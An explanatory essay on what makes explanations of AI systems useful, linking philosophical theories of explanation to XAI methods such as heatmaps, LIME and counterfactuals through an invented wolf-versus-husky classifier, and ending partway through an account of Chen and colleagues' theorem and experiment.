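# What makes an explanation of an AI system useful to the person who needs it

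## What are the parts of an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science that tries to explain why an AI system produced its output. The need for it grew with machine learning. Older "expert systems" followed rules that people had written, and one of them, MYCIN, which helped doctors choose drugs against infections, could answer questions about its advice and reasoning. Most machine-learning systems don't offer such explanations. Their behaviour depends on a great many numerical settings that a computer adjusted during training, so people often call them black boxes (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*).

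An explanation of an AI system can be accurate and still not help the person who asked for it, because it explains something other than what they wanted explained. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a scan really shows a tumour may gain little from a correct account of which parts of the scan most influenced the program. Looking at the parts of an explanation separately helps show how this can happen.

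Philosophers of science call what needs explaining the *explanandum* (plural *explananda*), and whatever someone offers to explain it the *explanans*. If one person asks "Why is there smoke?" and another answers "Because there is a fire", the smoke is the explanandum and the fire is the explanans. There is also a relation between the two that makes the fire, but not the day of the week, account for the smoke. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call this relation the explanatory link. Much of twentieth-century philosophy of explanation is a dispute about what the link consists of.

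### The deductive model

The modern discussion starts from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which divides an explanation into the explanandum, a sentence describing the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it. The distinction between the phenomenon and its description matters because the same event can be described in many ways, and an explanans that accounts for it under one description may not do so under another.

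One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then climbs fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and the mercury sinks into the wider space. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass does, and the column rises. Some of the statements in this account describe particular circumstances, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. The rest are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Put the two kinds together and the drop and the rise follow as a matter of logic. With C₁ to Cₖ for the circumstances, L₁ to Lᵣ for the laws, and E for the sentence that describes what happened, the pattern is:

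C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be deduced from the statements on its left. Everything on the left is the explanans, and E is the explanandum. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation. The description of what is being explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. Its sentences must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong supporting evidence instead of truth, but decided against it because an explanation that later findings overturned would then have been correct at first and incorrect afterwards,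 whereas in ordinary usage it was never correct.

The smoke example fails these conditions. "There is a fire" does not entail "there is smoke", because some fires burn clean. A deductive version would need a law about what burning damp wood gives off and the statement that the wood on this fire is damp.

The same pattern fits both explanation and prediction. Someone who supplies the laws and circumstances after E has happened is explaining it, while someone who derives E from them beforehand is predicting it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had taken account of its explanans in time could have used it to predict the phenomenon. Many everyday explanations fall short of this standard. People may say that a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.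 The standard is severe but practical, and XAI researchers apply a version of it when they show people an explanation and then ask them to predict what the system will do next.

### Why deduction is not enough

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher who became one of the model's main critics, wrote in *The First Decade (1948-57)* that the 1948 paper was epoch-making in hindsight but had rather little influence in its first ten years. The best known of the later objections, from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerned a flagpole. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, s = h / tan θ, so a 15-foot pole with the sun at about 37 degrees has a 20-foot shadow. This derivation meets the four conditions, and it seems to explain the shadow. But the formula can be rearranged as h = s tan θ to derive the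 height of the pole from the length of the shadow. The new derivation meets the conditions just as well, yet hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of why the pole is 15 feet high.

Salmon added a case about irrelevance. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills have nothing to do with why he fails to get pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents the two cases together and quotes Salmon's remark that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

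A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't explain it, an example that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses alongside the flagpole. Predicting something therefore doesn't prove that one has explained it. The barometer doesn't refute Hempel and Oppenheim's claim, which was that anything adequately explained could have been predicted. Salmon came to reject that claim as well. If a patient recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after a treatment that gives only a 20 per cent chance of quick recovery, the treatment can still be part of the explanation on Salmon's statistical account, provided that the explanation cites all the factors that change the odds, and no others, and gets the probabilities right.

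The flagpole and pill explanations seem to fail because neither cites a cause. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Salmon first tried to capture causal relevance with probabilities alone: within a class A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. But different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. If Y causes both X and Z, the pattern of statistical dependence is the same as if X caused Y and Y caused Z. Salmon later gave up the purely statistical approach and held that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led up to it, such as the paths of two billiard balls and their collision.

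James Woodward's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, applies more easily to AI because it requires neither laws of nature nor physical contact. On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C, and the standard example is a randomised experiment. A causal explanation must give the actual value of C and a generalisation, E = f(C), that together show how E would have differed if C had been different. For example, lengthening a pole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by making the ground slope away doesn't change the pole, so the pole's length explains the shadow's and not the reverse. Similarly, taking away Jones's birth control pills would not make him more likely to get pregnant, so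 the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

The generalisation need not hold everywhere. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force with which a spring pulls back when someone stretches it by a distance X. The law holds only until the spring breaks, but within that range it explains the spring's force.

How precisely someone states the explanandum also determines which details make a difference. On Michael Strevens's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, a full physical description of a rock hitting a window includes many details that affect only how the glass shatters. If the explanandum is that the window shattered, the explanans leaves those details out. But someone who asks why it broke into exactly these pieces needs many of them.

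Causal accounts of explanation are still debated. Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, dispute Woodward's view of what gives explanation its direction, and Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that some explanations, including mathematical ones, cite no causes. For the question of why an AI system gave a certain output, though, it is natural to start with the causal reading, in which the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum.

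### The same parts in an AI system

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In Räz's example, developers build one for animal photos by collecting images with correct labels ("cat", "dog") and letting a training procedure adjust the model's internal settings until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on labelled images that were not used in training. A high score shows that the model correctly labels photos like those in the collection, but it doesn't show how the model does this.

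Suppose a team trains a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which nearly every wolf stands in snow and nearly every husky stands on grass. Because snow separates the two labels so well, the trained model outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow in the background, whatever the animal looks like. It does very well on test photos from the same collection, but it labels a husky in snow as a wolf. This classifier is invented, and its behavior is simpler than any real network's, though researchers have run experiments with real photos of the two animals.

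The explanandum here is that the model labelled this photo "wolf", and the explanans is that there is snow in the background. The link is causal, because replacing the snow with grass and leaving the dog unchanged would change the label to "husky". The explanation can also be put in deductive form, with "this model outputs 'wolf' whenever there is snow in the background" in place of a law and the snow in this photo as the circumstance. Anyone who knew both could have predicted the label. The old objections to deductive explanations apply here too. One can infer from the label "wolf" that the photo contains snow, but the label does not explain the snow. The model also labels every snowy photo of an animal with a red collar "wolf", although the collar plays no part in it. The snow rule is hardly a law of nature, since it holds for a single program and might fail on pencil drawings or photos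 taken at night. That is a problem for Hempel and Oppenheim's account, which requires a law, but Woodward's requires only that the rule hold over some range of changes, as Hooke's law does.

Real networks are far more complicated than a single rule, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that explanations of this sort exist for them too. According to Prasetya's reply, *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, they went through four philosophical accounts of explanation and found that, on each of them, the complexity of the explanans or the explanandum doesn't change what makes something an explanation. Even if they are right, a person may be unable to follow the explanation.

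Since nobody can read a snow rule off a network's settings, researchers mostly rely on *post hoc* explanations, which a separate procedure produces once the model is finished. LIME, for instance, tries the model on many inputs near the one in question and fits a much simpler model to the results. Post hoc methods often produce a heatmap, which uses colour to show how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or word, influenced the output. For the husky in the snow, a good heatmap would highlight the background and not the dog. Räz notes that methods of this kind usually explain one output by reference to the trained model and leave the training out. A heatmap therefore can't show that the model came to depend on snow because of the photo collection it was trained on.

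*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses the Latin terms this way. The explanandum is a network's classification of an image, and the explanans is the heatmap that an algorithm such as Grad-CAM computes from it. The review reserves "interpretation" for a further step, in which a person infers something about the model from the heatmap. Nothing follows logically from a heatmap, because it is not a sentence. Bright colours over the background show which part of the image influenced the classification, but the viewer still has to work out that the influence came from the snow, rather than the pale light or the absence of trees, and that snow also leads to "wolf" in other photos. In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, the heatmap supplies some of the circumstances but none of the laws, much like the burst tyre explanation.

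Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output. Some researchers call it correctness or fidelity. A heatmap that highlighted the husky's muzzle would be unfaithful to the classifier that relied on snow, however sensible it looked. Freiesleben and König complain that many papers take it as a sign that a method works when its heatmaps highlight what a person would have looked at. This shows only that the heatmaps agree with human intuition. Zerilli likewise observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that the field has put ease of interpretation ahead of completeness and even realism.

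Woodward's account suggests checking faithfulness by altering the snow and seeing whether the label changes, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher paints over the snow with flat grey and the label flips to "husky". The loss of the snow may have caused the flip, but so may the grey, which resembles nothing in the training photos. Freiesleben and König warn that many explanation methods probe models on such unfamiliar inputs, where models are notoriously unreliable. If the grey itself affects the output, the test isn't a proper intervention, which must affect the output only through the change to the snow.

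### Actual reasons and good reasons

People also say they are explaining a decision when they mean they are justifying it. Theories of scientific explanation exclude this sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because they deal with why things happen. This sense is harder to exclude with AI systems, because their outputs look like judgements and people expect judgements to be justified. Freiesleben and König define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. They credit the philosopher Maya Krishnan with observing that in XAI either can be given without the other.

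The snow classifier labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the background, which is a very poor reason to believe that the animal is a wolf. If a photo of a real wolf in the snow had a caption citing the animal's long legs and yellow eyes, the caption may give good grounds for the label, but it would be a false account of how this model arrived at it. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, compares the network to a brain: a causal account of which neurons fired need not show whether a person's decision was justified, and the causal process inside a network need not correspond to justifying considerations either.

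People often justify what they did instead of giving their actual reasons, which they may not know. Freiesleben and König grant this but deny that it excuses the same practice in XAI, where they want explanations to be faithful to the process that led to the decision. Their demand is reasonable if the purpose is to find out how the model works. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanation" in this field refers only to how a model works, not how the world works, and called the term misleading. An engineer deciding whether to use the wolf classifier in summer needs to know that it relies on snow. But if a shepherd wants to know whether the animal in the photo is a wolf, the useful details are its legs and eyes, which a perfectly faithful heatmap of this model would not highlight.

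## What might a person want explained about an AI system?

The engineer and the shepherd may look at the same photo and the same label from the wolf classifier but want different things explained. The engineer has to decide whether to use the classifier in summer, while the shepherd wants to know what is standing near the sheep. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) uses the word "explanandum" for whatever a person fails to understand about a system. That may be an event inside the system, a decision, its behaviour under certain circumstances, or how to reach a goal by using it. For example, a driver might ask a navigation system why the fastest route doesn't continue over the freeway. One explanandum can have several explanations, and one explanation can serve several explananda, so someone can know that a method produces explanations without knowing what they explain.

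### Five candidates

When an image classifier labels a photo of a husky "wolf" because of the snow in the background, a person might want at least five things explained: that prediction, the model's general behaviour, one of its internal parts, an error, or the fact in the world that the model is supposed to predict. A good heatmap helps explain the prediction because it highlights the snow, but it doesn't explain the other four.

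The engineer wants the model's general behaviour explained. The model labels photos with snow "wolf" and photos without snow "husky", and a heatmap of one photo doesn't show that rule. Fifty heatmaps of snowy photos might suggest half of it, but the engineer would still have to find out what the model does with photos without snow. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) calls methods that explain single predictions local and methods that explain overall behaviour global. It recommends local methods for people who act on a decision or are affected by it, such as doctors and patients, and global methods for developers and auditors.

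A developer might instead ask what a part of the network does, such as a unit that becomes active whenever a photo has large white areas. The answer might be that the unit raises the score for "wolf". A heatmap over pixels doesn't show what happens inside the network.

The snow doesn't fully explain the error, because the model would correctly label a real wolf in the same snow for the same reason, with much the same heatmap. The husky's label is wrong because snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, and the model relies on snow because of its training photos. The heatmap shows neither fact. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical case in which a heatmap of a cancer image highlights the hospital's name. The paper calls the explanation accurate and the model faulty. A viewer can spot the fault at once, but only if they already know that a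 hospital's name is not a symptom.

Finally, the shepherd wants a fact about the world explained, namely whether this animal is a wolf and how wolves differ from huskies. The answer depends on the animal's anatomy, which this model does not use.

### Why this rather than that

The question "Why did the model label this photo 'wolf'?" can mean several things. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question has three parts, which he wrote as Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩. Pₖ is the topic, the fact that the person asks about. X is the contrast class, made up of that fact and the alternatives the person has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. An answer has the form "Pₖ, rather than the other members of X, because A".

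One of his examples is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It may mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Adam's hunger may answer the last question, but it doesn't explain why he chose an apple over a pear.

The snow explains why the model's label was "wolf" rather than "husky", but not why it was "wolf" rather than "fox", which wasn't one of the model's two labels. Suppose the team adds "fox" as a third label and retrains the model with photos of foxes, most of them also in snow, and the new model tells foxes from wolves by the amount of red in the picture. It now labels the husky in the snow "wolf" rather than "husky" because of the snow, and "wolf" rather than "fox" because nothing in the photo is red. A heatmap for the label "wolf" combines these two answers unless whoever computes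 it first chooses which label to compare with "wolf". The relevance relation also matters, because the engineer and the shepherd could both ask "Why wolf rather than husky?" when the engineer wants a cause inside the model and the shepherd wants features of the animal.

People often leave the contrast unstated. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) notes that in human conversation, someone usually needs an explanation because an event was unexpected, and the explainer has to relate it to the "foil", the event that the person expected instead. People also disagree about which contrasts they want. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of explanations of people's health, reports that 77 participants (11 per cent) gave varied views on comparing their own status with something or someone else's. Some wanted no comparison because, they said,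 everyone's circumstances differ.

### When purposes conflict

Counterfactual explanations, one kind of XAI method, have a contrast built in because they describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, if the snow had been grass, the label would have been "husky". Researchers proposed them as a way to understand a decision, contest it and obtain a better one. Freiesleben and König object that these purposes require different counterfactuals.

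Freiesleben and König use age as an example. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 23-year-old who earns £28,000 a year, and that either an income of £34,000 or an age of 40 would have reversed the decision. An applicant who still wants the loan can try to earn more but can't become 40, so an algorithm advising this applicant should leave age out. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs the counterfactual about age, because it may be evidence of discrimination. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but leaving age out to help the first applicant hides possible evidence from the second. Freiesleben and König think counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for someone who simply wants to understand the model, because they give so little insight into it.

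The bank could sensibly print both counterfactuals for this applicant, but that doesn't work in general, because dozens of changes might reverse a decision and listing them all would make the explanation long. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations slowed people's responses and left them less satisfied. Someone therefore has to choose which changes to mention. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that an organisation with several valid explanations can select one that isn't in the user's best interest. The bank has an obvious reason to prefer the counterfactual about income.

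In an example from Gilpin and colleagues, a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car swerved to spare a life, and a court wants to know which rules produced the decision and who is responsible for the damage. Their conclusion that an explanation made for one of these roles is useless for the others is too strong, because a court could hardly assign responsibility without some of what the developer wants to know. It does fit the passenger, who would gain little from a record of sensor readings.

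*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) sorts explanations by what a person wants to do with them. For example, people who want to generalise reliably about a model need "expectation-explanations", while people who want to justify using it need "role-explanations", which place the model in its social context. The typology rests on a view of causes close to Woodward's, in which an explanation identifies a point where someone could intervene. This view fits the loan case, where the applicant can't change their age, but the bank can stop its model from using age, and a regulator may be able to make the bank do so.

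### What people ask for

Much of the early evidence on users' questions came from people who design products for them. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 user experience and design practitioners and developed a taxonomy of the questions that users ask. The goals behind the questions ranged from gaining confidence in one's own decision to debugging the system. Designers are an indirect source, though, and can misjudge their audience. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, say explanations are hard to design partly because of a failure to imagine what people without technical training need.

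Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill asked users directly to test whether the foil matters as much with machines as it does between people. In *That's (not) the output I expected!* (2021), 181 participants saw how a text classifier had categorised texts, along with explanations of its choices. Factual explanations gave the reason for the category, and counterfactual ones gave the reason for that category instead of another. Riveiro and Thill predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit unexpected outputs. They were right about expected outputs. For unexpected outputs, neither kind seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what people needed.

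In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would prefer in scenarios where a text classifier did or didn't behave as expected. One group picked from a list that included a factual explanation, a counterfactual one, a hybrid, other information and no explanation. Another 55 participants answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When it didn't match, people choosing from the list agreed much less on what they wanted, while the free-text answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output. Because the two formats gave different results, Riveiro and Thill suspect that differences in method explain some of the disagreement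 in the literature.

These results support van Fraassen only in part. People's expectations affected which explanations they wanted, but when an output was surprising, explaining why the system chose that category rather than the expected one was not enough. Perhaps a surprised person suspects a mistake. If so, they want the error explained, and a list of words that would have changed the category doesn't explain why the system depends on those words. The studies also measured which explanations people preferred or found appropriate, and these may not be the ones that would help them.

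*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) discusses systems such as household robots, which people without expertise generally trust. It argues that when these users ask for an explanation, something has probably surprised them, and a good explanation helps them find out why the system reached a different conclusion from their own.

Other users have asked for things that no single explanation provides. Bove and colleagues cite a workshop on the design of a diagnostic tool, where many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the tool's scores for individual features. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that non-experts wanted to know whether an explanation was correct, ask their own questions, and see explanations for particular subgroups of the data.

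Bove and colleagues call an explanation mismatched when its format is not what the user wanted. It may have the wrong type (scores when the user wanted rules), the wrong locality (one case when the user wanted the whole model), the wrong goal (a factual account when the user wanted a causal one) or the wrong complexity. They distinguish mismatch from cases where an explanation contradicts what an expert knows. A zoologist who learns that the model relies on snow may be appalled, but the explanation has answered the question. Bove and colleagues also say mismatch can occur even when the model's predictions are accurate and its explanations faithful, so it can remain after engineers have solved every technical problem. "Format" is too narrow a word for all four faults, though. Someone can rewrite an overly complex explanation in simpler terms, but an explanation with the wrong locality explains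 something other than what the user asked about.

The person may not notice what an explanation leaves out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) warns that people may speculate wrongly about the missing parts of the causal story. Someone who sees the snow highlighted might suppose the model also checked the animal's legs. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) proposes using conversation to correct users who infer more from an explanation than it supports.

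### What current algorithms can answer

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue in *What do algorithms explain?* that XAI algorithms answer a very narrow range of questions. They imagine Alice, a curious user whose spam filter has just classified an email as spam, list seven questions she could reasonably ask, and rule out all but one as questions that XAI algorithms answer.

| Alice's question | Verdict of Renftle and colleagues |
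|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | Out: the answer depends on how developers trained the filter, which XAI algorithms ignore |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other email? | Stays |
| What distinguishes the two in the training data? | Out: either ordinary machine learning answers it, or it reduces to the question above |
| How does the filter work? | Out: this also depends on the training |
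| Does it work like Alice's old filter? | Out: two complex models hardly ever work the same way |
| Why does its classification differ from Alice's opinion? | Out: a complex model's classifications should differ from a person's |
| What distinguishes spam from normal email in general? | Out: this is about the world, not the filter |

The remaining question is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. The first difficulty is approximating the model. Researchers can train a simpler "surrogate" model to imitate the complex one, but the simpler they make it, the worse it usually imitates. The second is translating the model's inputs into terms people understand. This is trivial if an email filter's only input is a bit that is 1 when an email contains the word "money". If the input is instead a number computed from thousands of measurements, somebody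 has to discover that the number tends to be high when "money" appears, and there may be no word that the number tracks. The snow classifier is easy to approximate but hard to translate, because its rule is very short when stated in terms of snow but would be enormous as a function of the colours of individual pixels.

The argument is too strict as it stands. Renftle and colleagues set aside the question about a single email because they read it as a question about the filter's history. But they also describe another reading, in which someone changes a few words until the email passes and gives those words as the explanation. Existing algorithms do this. Renftle and colleagues could reply that such an algorithm approximates the model near one input, and they do count counterfactuals and feature scores as surrogate models in a footnote. But if the definition is that broad, Alice can get an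 answer about her email.

Renftle and colleagues' treatment of Alice's disagreement with the filter is even weaker. It is trivial that a complex model differs from a person, but how it differs is not trivial, and according to *Finding Uncommon Ground*, that is what surprised users are asking. Renftle and colleagues themselves say that one answer would be that the filter relies on different attributes than Alice does. She could find this out by comparing an explanation of how the filter works with her own reasons, if she knows what those reasons are.

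Some methods don't fit the scheme. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a given example had been missing from the training data, so they do concern how the model came about. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, describe two others. The information bottleneck framework can explain how models learn to generalise without showing what they have found in the data. "Data planing" removes a particular kind of information from the data and checks whether the model's performance suffers. This can identify something the model uses, but it doesn't yield a function. Renftle and colleagues write at one point that "almost all" algorithms address their core question, and that more cautious claim holds despite these exceptions. It covers heatmaps and LIME, the methods a user is most likely to meet.

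### Can explaining a model explain the world?

Renftle and colleagues report a consensus that explainable AI primarily explains models, not the phenomena they model, and Rudin made the same distinction. Philosophers of science have questioned how sharp this distinction is, because scientists now use neural networks to study phenomena they don't yet understand.

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the understanding people can get from a model is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it represents, rather than by the model's opacity. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents move house when too few of their neighbours are like them. If evidence about people's housing behaviour supports the model, it helps to explain why cities segregate, however someone programs it. Sullivan's test gives the right result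 for the snow classifier, since no evidence from zoology links snow in a photo to being a wolf. But nobody could apply the test without first finding out that the classifier relies on snow.

Boge and Mosig agree that a model needs such evidence but doubt that it is enough. Their counterexample is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It succeeded at a task that had been unsolved for half a century, and a large amount of good data links it to real proteins, but it doesn't provide a mechanism of folding. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart had already distinguished understanding a subject from understanding why a particular thing happens. In this case, scientists may understand proteins better as a subject because of AlphaFold2's predictions, without understanding why proteins fold as they do.

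Räz and Beisbart concluded that scientists need to understand how the network behaves in general. Boge and Mosig think it can be enough to know what the network has learned, even if nobody knows how it works. They cite particle physicists who trained a network to separate signals from background data. Adding certain physical quantities to the training data hardly improved the network's performance, but removing information about those quantities from the data ruined it. The network had evidently extracted that information already, though the experiment did not show how.

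This leads Boge and Mosig to distinguish XAI in a narrow sense, which explains the model, from XAI in a broad sense, which also covers the patterns that the model exploits and the real-world reasons for its success. To explain something about the world with a heatmap, they say, a researcher has to combine it with background knowledge, form a hypothesis and test the hypothesis on new evidence. For example, researchers needed simulations to find that AlphaFold2's confidence in each part of a structure could serve as a measure of that part's flexibility, and the simulations supplied the explanation.

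For the test, Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given what is already known, B:

power = [P(H | E and B) − P(H | not-E and B)] / [P(H | E and B) + P(H | not-E and B)]

The score runs from −1, when hypothesis H would perfectly explain the absence of evidence E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. A good test is a search for evidence that only one of two rival hypotheses explains.

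Suppose heatmaps of hundreds of wolf photos all highlight snow. Wolves might live only in snowy places, or photographers might prefer to photograph them there. Both hypotheses fit the heatmaps, but a survey of wolves could separate them. Suppose also that the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, that there are no others, and that the chance of finding many wolves on snowless land is 0.9 if the pattern comes from the photographers and 0.1 if it comes from the wolves. Finding many would raise the probability of the photographer hypothesis to 0.9, and not finding them would lower it to 0.1. That hypothesis's power to explain the finding is the difference between these two probabilities divided by their sum, (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and its rival's is −0.8. Many wolves do live without snow, so the heatmaps would have led to a true explanation of something in the world, namely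 how people photograph wolves, but the shepherd would still not know what the animal is.

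## Can an account of how a model decides show when it is wrong?

A faithful heatmap shows the shepherd that the wolf classifier relied on the snow. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who knows how a model reached its label also needs knowledge of the task to judge whether the label is right. They state the argument as a theorem, so readers can see what it assumes.

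### Three functions and a person's picture of them

The first function, f, gives the correct label for every input X. The second, g, is the model, so g(X) is the label that the model outputs. The third marks the model's errors:

z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and z(X) = 0 otherwise.

For the husky in the snow, f(X) is "husky", g(X) is "wolf" and z(X) is 1. These functions don't depend on what anybody believes. Someone who works with the model has their own approximation of each. Their fᴴ gives the labels they think are right, their gᴴ gives the outputs they expect from the model, and their zᴴ gives where they expect it to be wrong.

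The H stands for task intuition, which is whatever the person already knows or believes about the task, rightly or wrongly. In diagnosing prostate cancer, for example, it might include knowing where the prostate lies and that dark areas can be tumours. Being able to tell a heatmap's colours apart doesn't count, because it has nothing to do with the task.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned one of the three functions. Studies measure gᴴ by having people predict the model's output on new inputs (forward simulation), fᴴ by the accuracy of people's final decisions, and zᴴ by whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Good results on one measure therefore don't guarantee good results on another.

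How much an explanation could add also depends on the task. In an "emulation" task, such as sorting articles by topic, the model has to imitate people who already know the right answers, and they can tell whether its label is wrong without an explanation. In a "discovery" task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the right answers. Most tasks lie between the two, and where a task falls can depend on the person. Recognizing a wolf can be emulation for a zoologist and discovery for someone who has never seen one.

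### What the theorem says and assumes

The theorem applies to explanations computed from g alone, such as heatmaps, LIME and counterfactuals. It assumes that the label is the best one g can give, so the model contains no unused information that would have improved it. It also assumes that people use the information they have rationally and bring no task intuition.

Under these assumptions, an explanation can help a person predict a label they haven't seen. Once they have seen the label, the explanation can't further help them judge what the right answer is or whether the model has made an error. Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, is therefore impossible in a discovery task unless the person has some task intuition.

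The proof uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the idea of independence. Two things are independent, given a third, if someone who knows the third can learn nothing about one from the other. For example, a person who has read a newspaper story learns nothing more about whether it is true by reading a second copy.

In the diagram, the photo and the model produce the model's label, and the photo is linked to the true label through f. The two labels determine whether there is an error, and the explanation comes from the model and the photo. The explanation can carry information about the true label only if an open route connects them. One route goes through the photo, but it is blocked because the person already has the photo. Another goes back through the model to the model's label and then to the error, where it is blocked. The error is a common effect of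 the two labels, and a common effect connects its causes only for someone who already knows whether it occurred. So, given the photo and the model, the explanation is independent of the true label and of the error.

A real person doesn't know the whole model, so they learn something about it from the explanation. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the model's label already uses all the information it has. If it does, learning more about the model won't lead to a better label, and a person without task intuition can do no better than follow the model's.

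Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article the model labelled "sports". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with that label, and can then predict how the model will label other articles. But it doesn't know whether articles containing the string are about sports.

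A model's confidence scores can help people decide which labels to doubt, but a score of 90 per cent doesn't by itself show that such labels are right nine times in ten. Somebody has to check the scores against correct answers, and a person who relies on that check is using information about z as well as g. Chen and colleagues recommend including such information in explanations, for instance by telling users how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular word.

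### What the snow shows, and to whom

Suppose the wolf classifier labels 100 photos "wolf", of which 95 show wolves and 5 show huskies. All 100 heatmaps highlight the snow. A person who knows these totals but can't tell wolves from huskies should put the chance that any one label is wrong at 5 per cent, both before and after seeing its heatmap, because the heatmaps don't differ.

Someone who knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf can see that the model's reason is bad, and can expect errors on huskies in winter and wolves in summer. But the model still labels 95 of the 100 photos correctly, so they have to look at the animal to find out whether the label on a particular photo is right.

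This is also why explanations can help developers debug a model. A developer who recognises a husky can already see that "wolf" is wrong, but the heatmap suggests which other photos the model will get wrong. The theorem covers only single inputs. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues extend the framework to what people learn over many inputs, and again conclude that seeing how the model behaves improves a person's understanding of f or z only when combined with task intuition.

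They describe two kinds of intuition that can expose an error. One is about relevance, such as the intuition that a defendant's race should play no part in predicting whether they will reoffend. The other is about mechanism. People who believe that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a model that predicts reoffending because the defendant is well educated.

But the intuition may be wrong. In one of their examples, a model that detects fake hotel reviews treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. They first use this as a case where intuition rightly rejects an irrelevant word. Later they explain that the word is informative because the fake reviews in the dataset came from paid writers inventing stays at Chicago hotels, and people who make up a visit are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who followed the first intuition would reject labels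 that the model had got right for a good reason. An explanation might teach that reader something new about fake reviews, but only if they don't dismiss it.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight invented profiles that gave only age and education. Each profile came with a prediction and a highlight on the attribute that supposedly mattered most to the model. There was no real model, so the researchers could choose the predictions and highlights themselves. For 106 participants, they replaced the attribute names with "feature A" and "feature B" to remove any intuition about them.

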